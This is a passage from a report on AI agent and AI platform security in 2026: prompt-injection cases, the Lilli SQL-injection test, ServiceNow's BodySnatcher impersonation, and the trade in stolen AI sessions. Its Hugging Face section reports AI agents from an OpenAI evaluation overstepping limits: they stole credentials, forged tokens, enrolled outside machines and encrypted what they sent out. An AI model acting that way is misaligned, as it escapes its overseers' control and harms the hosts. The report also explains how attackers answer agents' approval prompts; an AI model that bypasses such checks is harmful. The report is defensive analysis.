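The best argument for the identity side is that limits on what an agent can do still hold when the model is fooled. Kirk and Daly cite the security organisation OWASP, which says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent prompt injection completely. They conclude that companies should limit what a fooled agent can do, since agents "can't expose secrets they were never given". Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* adds that a company can revoke a compromised agent's tokens at once, which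 is much easier if the agent has its own.

AgentForger supports this view. The forged agent used an employee's existing connections, so its actions looked like the employee's. If OpenAI had required an administrator to register every new agent before it could use company data, that would probably have stopped the attack. Okta has a commercial reason to favour this view because it sells products for managing agent identities, but the argument does not depend on whose product a company buys.

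The isolation side replies that a valid credential identifies the agent but doesn't show whose instructions it is following. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and found that every current method authenticates the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, and that none checks the instructions the agent is following. An attacker can take control of an agent halfway through a task while its credentials remain valid. The researchers call valid credentials necessary but not sufficient.

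In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison writes that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Companies can check for these conditions without judging whether a particular email is an attack. If an agent that reads strangers' email has no private data to reveal, or no way to send anything out, planted text cannot make it leak data. Guan makes a similar point about build systems, where agents handle strangers' text in the same place as commands and keys.

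Isolation can make an agent less useful, because customers often want the dangerous combination of abilities. Petra's assistant is useful because it can read a customer's complaint, look up the specification and send a reply. SC Media likewise objects that very tight restrictions can stop an agent from doing its job. Isolation also would not have protected Drift's customers, because the attackers took the customers' tokens directly from the vendor.

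A possible middle course is to have a separate program check each action before the agent carries it out. Otsuka and colleagues describe such systems, which can block an action even when the credential allows it. But these systems check the action, not the reason for it. If company policy lets Petra's assistant email a supplier, the program will approve the message whether the instruction came from Petra or from a line planted by an attacker.

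Approval prompts, which are meant to check that the user wants each action, were unreliable in several of these cases. Users of the GitHub connector could switch them off, AgentForger's instructions switched them off for the user, and LayerX's extension answered them itself. Lee, whose employer sells controls for agents, sensibly concludes from AgentForger that the approval setting should be kept where the agent cannot change it. This would not have helped the user who approved Zenity's plan, because the plan looked harmless.

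### Where narrower permissions would have helped

Permissions matter to both sides, since removing one can shrink an agent's identity and also break Willison's dangerous combination. Their likely effect varies widely among the six cases:

| Case | Narrower permission | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub connector | Access to the public repository only | Would have prevented the leak of private data |
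| Codex branch name | A token limited to the repository in use | Would have protected the user's other repositories, but not stopped the theft |
| Comment and Control | Only the tools needed for the task, and no unnecessary secrets | Would probably have prevented most of the leaks |
| AgentForger | Connectors that cannot send mail or messages | Would have closed the main route out, but only for staff who do not need to send |
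| ClaudeBleed | No access to sensitive sites | Would have protected those sites, but left Claude open to commands on others |
| Zenity's email attack | No access to the mail site | Would have stopped this version, but also the email summary the user wanted |

Tighter permissions would have helped most with the coding agents, whose tasks are fairly narrow. An agent that reviews code for security can usually read the code and write comments without a general command tool. The browser cases are harder, because no OAuth grant limits Claude in Chrome to reading. A company can block whole websites, but it cannot easily let the extension read Petra's mail while preventing it from using a login code it finds there.

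The vendors' fixes also suggest that neither side's answer covers every case. The Codex and AgentForger flaws were conventional programming mistakes that OpenAI could fix without removing anything users needed. ClaudeBleed looks similar, since the extension failed to check who was giving it commands, and better authentication should solve that. In the other three cases, the agents read text they were supposed to read, so the vendors could make the attacks harder but could not remove the cause without changing what the agents were for.

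## Why companies' own AI platforms became targets, January to July 2026

A company's internal AI system can be a better target than the mail server and file storage it draws on, because it brings their contents together and often has permission to act on them. Two cases that became public in early 2026, one at the consulting firm McKinsey and one in software from ServiceNow, suggest what an intruder could gain. Security researchers carried out both attacks as tests, so they are not evidence that criminals were already attacking such systems. A third case, at the AI company Hugging Face in July, was a real intrusion in which most of the access came through stolen credentials.

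### What an attacker gains

Depending on how a company has set up its internal AI system, an attacker who gets in can gain:

- Staff conversations. McKinsey's platform reportedly kept 46.5 million messages in one database.
- Company documents that somebody has already collected and made searchable, which at McKinsey included decades of the firm's own research.
- Authority to act in connected systems. The ServiceNow flaw allowed a stranger to have an AI agent create an administrator account.
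- Influence over what staff are told, since McKinsey kept its assistant's instructions in a database that an intruder could change.
- Paid computing, which was all that most customers of LLMjacking wanted, and occasionally models that outsiders cannot buy, as with the leaked xAI key.
- Activity that looks normal. ServiceNow's software treated whatever the attacker did as the work of the employee the attacker was impersonating.

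Mail servers also store conversations, and file servers can also be searched, but an AI assistant leaves a thief less work. Suppose someone has stolen Petra's session and wants to know which of the pump manufacturer's products are failing. On the file server, they would have to guess which folders matter, and copying thousands of files might set off an alert. With her assistant, they could ask which pumps customers had complained about most this year and get a summary with links to the sources. A product manager might well ask the same question, so the thief would be hard to spot in the logs.

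### The attack on Lilli

McKinsey built its AI platform, Lilli, for a workforce of more than 43,000. Consultants use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search the firm's research. The main account of the attack on Lilli is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published by the attacker, CodeWall. CodeWall is a startup that sells security testing by an AI agent, which looks for ways into a company's systems without human direction.

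McKinsey had not asked for the test. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that he had asked an AI model for prominent organisations with public policies on reporting security flaws, and it picked McKinsey. Price said CodeWall regarded following McKinsey's policy as authorisation.

On February 28, 2026, the agent started with a domain name and no login. It found public documentation for more than 200 of the platform's endpoints, the addresses where other programs can send requests. Of these, 22 did not require a login.

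One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database. Lilli handled the text of each query safely, but it pasted the field names directly into the command it sent to the database, so anyone who could choose a field name could change the command. This is an old kind of flaw called SQL injection. The error messages repeated parts of the command, and after 15 attempts the agent had learned enough from them to make the database return live data. CodeWall said the agent could read and change the entire production database within two hours. Price put the cost of the AI use at $20.

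Lilli had been running for over two years, and McKinsey's own scanners had not found the flaw. A popular free scanner that CodeWall tried also missed it, perhaps because such tools mostly test the values in a request and not the field names.

CodeWall reported its findings to McKinsey on March 1. By the end of the next day, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, taken a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on March 9.

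### How much the agent reached

Besides the messages, CodeWall reported finding 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages that the platform had cut from McKinsey's documents to search them. A second flaw let the agent open other people's records, and by combining the two flaws it could read individual employees' search histories.

The count of 46.5 million messages is roughly plausible. CodeWall says Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt and its answer count as two messages, 500,000 prompts a month would produce 12 million messages a year and take nearly four years to reach the total. McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, so it was at most a little over three years old. Either staff sent more than 500,000 prompts a month, or the total includes something besides prompts and answers.

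It is less clear how much of this the agent read. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that analysts criticised CodeWall for publishing no screenshots or other proof, and said its figures may be counts of database rows rather than of records CodeWall had retrieved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* relies only on CodeWall's post and says the access "reportedly" happened.

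CodeWall reported "95 configs across 12 model types", a count that covers model settings as well as system prompts, the standing instructions that a platform adds to each conversation. It said separately that Lilli's system prompts were in the database it could write to. Several accounts, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) by Jon Iwry of the business school's Accountable AI Lab, say that the agent could have changed 95 system prompts, but the number of writable prompts may be lower.

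CodeWall said it limited its testing to verification, and it did not report changing any prompt. A malicious intruder could have changed one with a single request, perhaps telling Lilli to play down certain risks or to put confidential details into answers that consultants would then copy into clients' documents. Consultants would have had little reason to doubt advice from the firm's own tool. Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace in the logs depends on the company, although CodeWall says it leaves none. A database can record every change, and a daily comparison with an approved copy would reveal an altered prompt.

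McKinsey confirmed the flaw in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the problem within hours. With help from an outside forensics company, the firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other outsider had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two accounts are compatible if the agent mostly counted records and opened only a few. ig.technology reports McKinsey as saying that the files themselves were in separate storage and never at risk, although CodeWall says it found direct download addresses for them. McKinsey's statement covers only client information. The company did not deny that an outsider could have read employees' other messages or rewritten the prompts, and the reliability of a "no evidence" finding depends on the logs the investigators had.

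### What Lilli shows about stolen identities

The 22 endpoints answered requests from people who had not signed in, and nobody stole a credential in this attack. Giving every consultant a security key, limiting sessions or binding tokens would therefore have made no difference.

The case is therefore good evidence of how much a company may collect in one AI system, but it doesn't show how easily someone could steal a Lilli session or how much they could take with it. CodeWall's figures average about 800 messages per account. Unless other flaws let users see each other's records, a thief with an ordinary consultant's session would get roughly that many messages, not 46.5 million, and could not change the prompts.

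A thief with a consultant's session could search the firm's research as the consultant does, which may be the more valuable part of the access. An administrator's session would be far more valuable if it allowed changes to the prompts. To estimate the damage a stolen AI identity could do, a company therefore has to assess each role separately and check whether users can open other people's records by requesting them directly.

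### BodySnatcher

In the ServiceNow case, an attacker could impersonate an employee without stealing anything from them. ServiceNow's software runs help desks and other internal services for large organisations. Staff can use its chatbot, Virtual Agent, to order equipment or file a support ticket from Slack or Microsoft Teams. They don't have to log in to ServiceNow, so the chatbot has to work out which employee is writing.

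ServiceNow checks messages sent to its chatbot from outside services in two stages. A fixed secret shows that the message comes from an approved service, and ServiceNow then matches the person writing to an account. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both stages were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any customer where these connections were active. To pass the second stage, an attacker needed only an email address, without a password, a second factor or a login through the company's single sign-on.

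Costello named the attack BodySnatcher. It counts as forging credentials rather than copying them, because the attacker claims to be a particular employee and the service accepts the claim. The employee can do little about this, since changing a password or ending every open session would not stop an attacker who is using neither.

Costello considered the risk from impersonation alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could write to a human support worker in an administrator's name and ask for a new account, but the reply would go to an address the attacker did not control.

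AI agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found that a message to the chatbot could start any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to run, even one the company had never made available in a chat. One of ServiceNow's sample agents could create records in any table of a customer's database. In the test, Costello posed as an administrator and told this agent to create an account with administrator rights. An ordinary password reset then gave Costello access to the account.

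ServiceNow had set the agent to ask for confirmation before each step. Costello could not see the questions but could guess when they would come, and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. Approval prompts work only if the rightful user answers them, but the attacker had started this conversation, so the agent was asking the attacker for permission.

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the sample agent. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install the update themselves. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, when the flaw became public, that there was no evidence of criminal use. CISA's assessment in the GCVE vulnerability record also found no such evidence.

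AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found by then. That claim is hard to check, but the vulnerability could have affected many companies, since nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use the affected products.

AppOmni warns that customers can build agents just as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. It mainly recommends requiring a second factor when linking a chat user to an account, which would have stopped the attack before any agent started. It also advises companies to approve agents before staff can use them, and to switch off those that nobody uses, because the attack only needed an agent to be switched on, even if it had been idle for months.

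### The credentials taken at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for researchers and companies. In July 2026, intruders that turned out to be AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation ran code on a machine that processes uploaded datasets. They then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A cluster is a group of computers that works as one system, here managed by the widely used Kubernetes software.

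OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. Hugging Face gave its own reconstruction in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the IT company noze summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Together they describe these credentials and their uses:

| Credential | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|
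| Temporary credentials of a processing machine | Requested new tokens for programs running in the cluster |
| A program's own cluster token | Read the secret of a tool that manages access to the clusters |
| The access tool's secret | Gained administrator-level access beyond the first cluster |
| A key for signing identity tokens | Forged tokens, and used one to download a private file from a user's account |
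| A key for joining the company's private network (VPN) | Added outside machines to the network |
| Access to the code repositories | Changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request |

The agents also took credentials for several public cloud services and for the company's messaging system.

The agents spread mostly through the access tool. According to noze, a setup error had given the tool's shared account full administrator rights in several clusters, so one stolen secret gave access to all of them. OpenAI says the secret was first used for read-only administrator-level access, but that agents soon afterwards created programs in other clusters with deep control of the machines they ran on. It says the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator access in multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

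The signing key was valuable in a different way, because a thief who copies it can make new tokens at any time. Short token lifetimes do not prevent this. Hugging Face had to replace the key, and until it did, every service that trusted the key would accept forged tokens.

Narrow permissions stopped some attempts. One agent obtained a processing machine's temporary credentials and used them to try to list more of the cluster and read its stored secrets. OpenAI reports that the cluster denied these requests because the credentials covered only the machine and the program on it. The access tool's account would have been much less useful to the agents if Hugging Face had limited its permissions in the same way.

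Working out which credentials to replace was also difficult because the agents had encrypted and compressed much of what they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators had to decrypt the data to find the rest. A company that replaced only the credentials visible in its logs would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

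### Network restrictions as a backstop

Despite all these credentials, the agents never got into the main database behind Hugging Face's public site. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* says two network restrictions blocked their attempts. One was a private link, which keeps a database's traffic off the public internet. The other was an allow-list, which accepts connections only from approved addresses. The same kind of rule stopped attackers from using a stolen Drift token to get into Okta's Salesforce system.

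The agents read a smaller internal database that belonged to the dataset service. OpenAI first said its models had breached the production database, but SOC Prime treats Hugging Face's later account as more precise.

Hugging Face also had network protection around its code repositories, but the agents got past it by using the stolen VPN key to enrol an outside machine, which then counted as part of the company's network. On July 12 they could reach 181 enrolled devices this way, according to noze. The restriction on the repositories therefore depended on another bearer credential, the VPN key. The database's allow-list kept the agents out, presumably because it did not include the VPN or the machines they had taken over.

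Tailscale, which makes the VPN, confirmed that an agent had used a stolen key. It said Hugging Face could have reduced the risk by letting programs prove their identity without a saved key and by logging network traffic. It said safer default settings could also have helped, though these are partly Tailscale's responsibility.

A network restriction might have helped McKinsey most. CodeWall's agent reached Lilli over the public internet, and it could not have used the 22 open endpoints if McKinsey had accepted connections only from its own network. A dishonest employee, or an attacker who controlled an employee's laptop, could still have exploited the database flaw. The restriction would also have inconvenienced consultants, who often work in clients' offices and would have had to connect to the company network before using Lilli.

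A restriction is harder to design for ServiceNow's chatbot because outside chat services need to reach it. A customer could accept messages only from the addresses of the services it uses. That would block a stranger on a rented server, but not one who sent messages through an approved service.

Iwry recommends separating AI systems from a company's other core systems. Full separation would defeat the purpose of an assistant like Petra's, but Petra never needs to connect directly to the database that stores everyone's conversations or to the page where administrators edit the prompts. Her employer could allow only a few machines to connect to either one without her noticing.

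### Were these just ordinary software failures?

Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, thought the Lilli case had little to do with AI. In comments quoted by The Stack, he called the flaws "classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system". AppSec, or application security, is the work of keeping ordinary software safe.

A lot of evidence supports this. Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, and giving every customer the same secret is much like shipping a product with a default password. The GCVE record lists BodySnatcher under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category unrelated to AI. According to noze, three common configuration mistakes, involving the access tool, the signing key and the VPN key, caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Wharton discusses Lilli alongside Sears Home Services, which left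 3.7 million transcripts from its customer chatbot in databases without a password.

If Rai is right about the causes, the fixes are familiar too. Every endpoint should require a login unless there is a reason for it not to, each customer should have its own secret, and shared accounts should not have administrator rights.

BodySnatcher is the best evidence that AI still mattered, because Costello described how the same flaw let an attacker send the help desk a misleading message without agents, but become an administrator with them. The sample agent was a program with too many permissions, and a conventional program able to create any record would have been equally dangerous. But companies are more likely to give such broad access to an agent, because its tasks are harder to predict. A conventional chatbot doesn't need that access, because it follows routines that a developer wrote in advance,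 such as resetting a password.

AI also made the attacks cheaper. Attackers used to be fairly unlikely to exploit an obscure flaw if finding it took a skilled person several days. The flaw in Lilli had been there for two years when CodeWall's agent found it for $20. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion in its report, which noze quotes: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." This applies to all software, not only AI systems, so it is a reason to fix old flaws faster everywhere.

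Rai made an exception for the writable prompts, describing them as a risk that traditional security frameworks have no category for. This goes too far, because security engineers have always tried to protect data from unauthorised changes as well as from theft, and the measures Wharton recommends for prompts, such as version histories, access controls and audit trails, are standard.

However, tampering with a prompt is harder to notice than most other tampering. An intruder who changed the maximum pressure in one of the pump manufacturer's data sheets would leave a wrong figure that any engineer could check. If the intruder instead changed the prompt so that the assistant overstated pressure limits, the answers would vary with each question, and Petra might attribute a strange one to the model's usual mistakes.

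Iwry advises that, after any break-in, companies ask whether a model's behaviour changed and whether they need to recheck its answers. The pump manufacturer could restore the prompt quickly, but it would need much longer to find every engineer who had received a wrong limit. It could find them only if it had kept the conversations, and keeping them gives attackers something else to steal.

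## The trade in live AI sessions, August to November 2026

Most of the credentials stolen at Hugging Face belonged to programs and machines. That same summer, criminals were also taking over individual users' AI accounts by replaying session tokens stolen from their browsers. Infostealers had collected such tokens for years, along with other data from infected computers. By August 2026, some criminals were searching the stolen data specifically for AI sessions, then using or selling the ones that still worked.

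### Sorting stolen data for AI sessions

Buyers in 2023 could already choose infostealer logs by the websites they covered. Okta found software on sale in 2026 that reads through large numbers of logs and lets its user pick out session tokens for AI services. Kirk (2026), also writing for Okta, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that sellers advertise the tokens with "checkers", programs that test whether a token still works.

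Sorting logs lets criminals sell data they used to waste. Someone who bought a log for its bank logins would probably have ignored a Claude cookie until it expired, but a seller who sorts the same log can sell the cookie to a customer who wants only AI access.

The customer then loads the token into an "anti-detect" browser, a program designed to use stolen sessions without setting off security checks. Many of these programs can also send traffic through a proxy, so a service that checks for impossible travel, such as a user who appears in Oslo and Jakarta within an hour, may not flag the session.

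The trade is older than these tools. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike dates it to late 2022, when ChatGPT first became popular, according to Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface*. Kirk thinks rising prices for the best models have made theft more attractive since then. That is plausible, but good figures for the growth are hard to find. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in a category that combines attacks on AI systems with attacks that only used AI as a tool, so the figure does not measure the trade in accounts.

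### One free batch of logs

The most detailed count comes from a batch of logs that someone released on a Telegram channel on August 2, 2026. Sellers give some logs away to attract paying subscribers. This batch was 7 gigabytes and had 5,871 folders, each from one infected machine. The machines were in 162 countries.

Okta searched the files with its own text patterns and with TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds secrets. It counted the distinct login cookies for each provider, the cookies whose expiry date had not passed by August 2, and the machines they came from. The shares in this table follow from its counts:

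| Provider | Distinct tokens | Unexpired | Share unexpired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 | 82% | 154 |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 88% | 86 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

Three smaller AI services, Character.ai, Poe and Pika, had 86 tokens between them.

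OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted its tokens separately. OpenAI encrypts the contents of its login tokens, and most of the 2,937 encrypted tokens in the batch were from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but can still replay it. Okta also found 555 unencrypted tokens of a similar kind, probably for AI services. It reported 1,843 unexpired tokens, apparently out of the combined 3,492, which would be 53%.

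Tokens can do some harm even after they expire. Nearly 18% of all unencrypted tokens of this kind, for AI and other services, contained a readable name, phone number or email address. A criminal could use these details to write a convincing message about a service the victim uses.

### Unexpired tokens and usable ones

A cookie's expiry date only sets when the browser should stop sending it. The provider can cancel the session earlier, for instance when the user signs out, but the copy in the thief's log keeps its old date, so Okta would have counted it as unexpired. Kirk's summary calls the tokens "valid, unexpired", but Okta did not report testing them, and testing would have meant entering strangers' accounts.

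Even an unexpired token may not work. Okta points out that some companies monitor stolen data for their employees' accounts and lock any they find, while others accept connections only from approved addresses. A few services have begun to tie sessions to one device. At most, then, the 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens could have worked on August 2, and the real number was probably lower.

Okta did not explain the gap between Anthropic's 29% and Google's 94%. One likely reason is that Google's cookies have later expiry dates, so in a log several months old, Google's cookies still look valid but Claude's do not. The logs may also differ in age. The gap does not mean that Claude accounts were safer.

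The count of API keys is more reliable, because TruffleHog can check a key with the service that issued it. It found 24 that still worked, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. Most people who use a chatbot never create an API key, so a low number is expected from a batch of mostly ordinary computers.

Okta concluded that "the majority of infected machines" held AI-related session tokens. This depends on whether Google cookies count as AI-related. A Google cookie can open Gemini, but it also opens Gmail and YouTube, and millions of people who have never used Gemini have one. Microsoft and Amazon also use one login for all their services, so the Amazon row includes people who only shop there.

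Google tokens were on 71% of the machines, and Anthropic tokens on 7%. If no machine appears twice, tokens for the seven services other than Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on 750 machines, or 13%. Those services include Notion, which many people use just for notes. Including OpenAI would raise the share considerably, but Okta did not say how many machines OpenAI's tokens came from. At Anthropic's rate of about 1.4 tokens per machine, they would have come from roughly 2,100 machines, or 36%. The share of machines with a token for a dedicated AI service could therefore be close to half or well below it, depending on how many people used several services.

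Okta sells a product that detects hijacked sessions, so it benefits from reporting a large number. But it published the table that makes this check possible, and it warned that the order of the providers reflects this batch and not their popularity. One free batch is also a poor guide to the whole market, because sellers may keep their newest logs for subscribers and people who download infected games are not typical office workers.

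### The Claude sessions stolen in August

In late August 2026, Anthropic began emailing Claude users whose sessions had been stolen and used. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* quotes the company's explanation that ordinary infostealers had copied the sessions along with many other things, and that a "bad actor has now started picking the Claude sessions out" and using them.

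Anthropic named six infostealers: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Phones and tablets did not seem to be involved. Hudson Rock also found Lumma on a Context.ai employee's computer before the Vercel breach. According to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, none of the six was built specifically to attack Claude.

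Anthropic said it had no reason to believe that Claude was the source of the malware. According to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026), the user who posted the email on Reddit had installed a pirated game from a Russian underground forum. Two-factor authentication had not protected this user.

Anthropic told users that their computers might have been infected "for some time", so a victim could have picked up the malware months earlier and noticed nothing until someone sorted the log. The clearest sign was a usage limit that seemed to refill and then drain while the user was away.

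Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions, which made the thieves' copies useless but also logged users out on their own devices. It removed the saved payment card from each account and refunded the charges it traced to the thieves. Subscriptions continued until the end of the paid period. But the malware stayed on the computer and could copy the new session as soon as the user logged in again.

Anthropic has not said how many accounts were affected, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026), and it did not answer Engadget's questions. Okta's 164 unexpired tokens could therefore be a small or large part of the problem.

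### What a thief can do with one Claude account

A Claude subscription includes a limited usage allowance. A thief who uses it up inconveniences the owner and leaves Anthropic to pay for the computing. Further losses depend on the owner's settings. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*, written for the security company Malwarebytes, explains that subscribers can buy usage credits in advance to continue past the allowance. They can set a monthly spending limit or have none, and can have Claude buy more credits automatically when the balance runs low. If automatic purchases are on, a thief can keep spending until the account reaches any monthly spending limit or the card stops working.

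Thieves can take money more directly by buying gift subscriptions through a victim's account. In *session hijacked bank account drained*, a victim who writes online as cyborghound listed three gifts that someone bought this way within two minutes: one month each of Claude's Max 20X, Max 5X and Pro plans. They cost $341.12 in total, about what was left on the card. Accounts with other email addresses redeemed the codes immediately. The victim's Google account showed a session on a Windows computer, though the victim had never owned one.

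This is one person's account, but Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes the same fraud by thieves who got in through leaked passwords or stolen browser sessions. Gifts are useful to a thief because they move the value to another account. Ending the stolen session does not reverse a gift code that someone has already redeemed, although the provider could still cancel the subscription. This helps explain why Anthropic removed saved cards as well as ending sessions.

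### Resale prices

Thieves with many accounts can also sell access to them. Engadget reports that researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced hijacked accounts to services called transfer stations. These services pool stolen credentials and sell access to AI models for much less than the normal price. They resemble the reverse proxies of 2024, which did the same with stolen API keys.

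Kirk found access offered at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. At that discount, a month of Max 20X, which cost cyborghound $213.20, would sell for about $21 to $64. That range includes the $30 for 30 days that Sysdig found in 2025, though the services and models differ.

Much of the cheap access comes from people who open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free credits, so a low price does not prove that the seller stole a session. One such service, Poison Claude, used the $100 bonus credits that Amazon gives to new cloud customers, and an error by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. Another said it relied on credits for startups, which can reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. The AI companies and cloud providers pay for this fraud, while session theft also harms the account holder. Kirk separates the two schemes but gives only one price range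 for the whole market, so the price of a stolen session alone is unclear.

Demand comes partly from places where people cannot buy the models legally. Kirk thinks it highly probable that users in China are among the customers, because the leading American models are unavailable there. In 2024, Sysdig found a similar customer in Russia.

### Reported losses

The largest reported losses are far greater than anything in the Claude emails. In April 2026, a software architect received a bill for $25,000. Another organisation lost nearly $1 million before it discovered and stopped the fraud. An AI testing organisation in Okta's study lost $600,000 in credits.

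Okta attributes the $600,000 loss to a stolen API key and does not say how the thieves got access in the other two cases. API keys seem more likely there too, because a subscription stops at its limit unless its owner has paid for more, whereas an API account without a cap can run up charges as fast as the provider processes requests. These three cases are good evidence that stolen AI access can be very expensive, but they reveal little about session theft.

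CrowdStrike's best-known example also involves a company account. Axios reported that a criminal group sent nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes, or nearly 100,000 a minute, in what CrowdStrike called an LLMjacking campaign. That is nearly 4,000 times the rate recorded on Permiso's bait key in 2024, which was used for 75,000 successful calls in two days, or about 26 a minute.

The cost of those two minutes depends on what the requests were for. If each had been an ordinary chat at Permiso's average of just under five cents, together they would have cost about $9,000. But thieves also send requests only to find out which models a key can reach, and these may cost nothing. Axios did not report the cost or how the group got its access.

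No employee could type that fast, so a limit on requests per minute should stop an attack like this one. A slower thief would be harder to notice. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told Axios that companies expect agents to work at odd hours, so activity at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of theft. A spending alert that someone reads the next day would catch the slow thief before the bill grew very large, but it would come too late to stop a two-minute burst.

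### Infostealers with rules for AI tools

The infostealers mentioned in Anthropic's email could steal a Claude session without a special feature because they already copied browser cookies. Coding agents store their logins in their own files, which a general-purpose infostealer may not search, but several newer infostealers do.

The main account is Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, written for Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast antivirus. Many infostealers copy files from a list of folders and filenames that the operator can update remotely. To start stealing from a new AI tool, the operator often only has to find out where the tool saves its files and add that location to the list. Computers that are already infected then receive the new list, so someone whose computer was infected in spring could lose the login for an agent installed in autumn.

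Rubín found rules for these AI tools:

| Infostealer | AI tools whose files it looks for | What Gen counted |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera | Cline, Continue | With Remus, detections among tens of thousands of customers in three months |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Counted together with Amatera |
| CallbackBeaver | Cursor, Claude | More than 5,000 samples in 30 days |
| Djinn Stealer (on Macs) | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | No figure |

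Five less common infostealers had similar rules, and Rubín writes that another one appears almost every day.

These figures count detections and samples, not thefts. A detection means that Gen's software recognised the malware on a customer's computer, often before it could send anything. Rubín says that the figures do not represent successful infections and that the groups may overlap. A sample is one distinct copy of a program. Criminals produce many slightly different copies to avoid recognition, so 5,000 samples could mean few victims or many.

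An infection exposes an AI login only if the victim has one of the listed tools and that tool has saved a credential in a form the malware can use. Rubín adds that a stolen MCP settings file does not give access to every service it lists, because some connectors use short-lived credentials or ask the user to log in.

The AI-specific infostealers are also a small part of the problem. Gen detected infostealers of all kinds on the computers of more than 3.3 million customers in the first half of 2026, and on those of more than 500,000 in a typical month. Gen sells protection against infostealers, so it has a reason to stress the newest threat. But other researchers can check which files an infostealer looks for, and the malicious Nx and Bitwarden packages had already searched for many of the same ones. There is therefore good evidence that thieves want these files, though how many they have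 stolen is unknown.

Okta's batch of logs included one from a Windows computer in Israel infected with Remus, an infostealer with rules for AI tools. The computer's user had downloaded a tampered copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. The log held OpenAI session data from the user's third Chrome profile. Remus took the session from the browser, where an older infostealer would also have found it.

Some attackers target people who are likely to have AI tools. TechRadar's *Infostealers are being disguised as Claude Code* reports Kaspersky's finding that online advertisements led people to fake download sites for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sites gave Windows users the infostealer Amatera and Mac users another called Atomic Stealer. Anyone looking for a coding agent is probably a developer, with source code and cloud keys on the infected machine.

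The malware may also take the agent's saved conversations, which can reveal the names of internal servers, known faults and sometimes a password that someone pasted in. Changing the login does not stop the thief from reading the stolen conversations.

### Could a stolen Claude session reach company mail?

On September 2, the technology publication VentureBeat claimed in a headline about the August thefts that stolen Claude cookies could reach company Gmail through permissions that "no IT admin can revoke". Despertar Matinal's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026) republished the article, whose summary states that "some hijacked accounts held standing access into corporate Gmail and Drive". According to ClawBeat's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026), the claim concerns accounts that people open themselves and pay for by card, which are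 usually outside their employer's identity system.

Applied to Petra, the product manager, it would run like this:

1. Petra pays for a Claude account of her own, because she likes it better than the assistant her employer licenses.
2. She connects her work Gmail and Google Drive to it.
3. An infostealer on her home computer copies her Claude session cookie.
4. The thief replays the cookie and asks Claude to search her mail.
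5. Her employer cannot end the session, because it does not control the Claude account.

Anthropic's documentation supports most of these steps. *Use Google Workspace connectors* confirms that the Gmail and Drive connectors are available to all users, including those without a company plan. Claude can search and read mail, write drafts, send messages, and read or share files in Drive. It cannot open email attachments. By default it asks for approval before it acts, but in a stolen session the thief would give that approval, as in the ServiceNow attack.

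The thief would not get a copy of Petra's Gmail token. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* tested the Slack connector and found that Anthropic's servers store the tokens and attach them to each request. Ending the Claude session would therefore cut off the thief's access to Slack, and presumably to Gmail. Files the thief had already read or shared would still be exposed.

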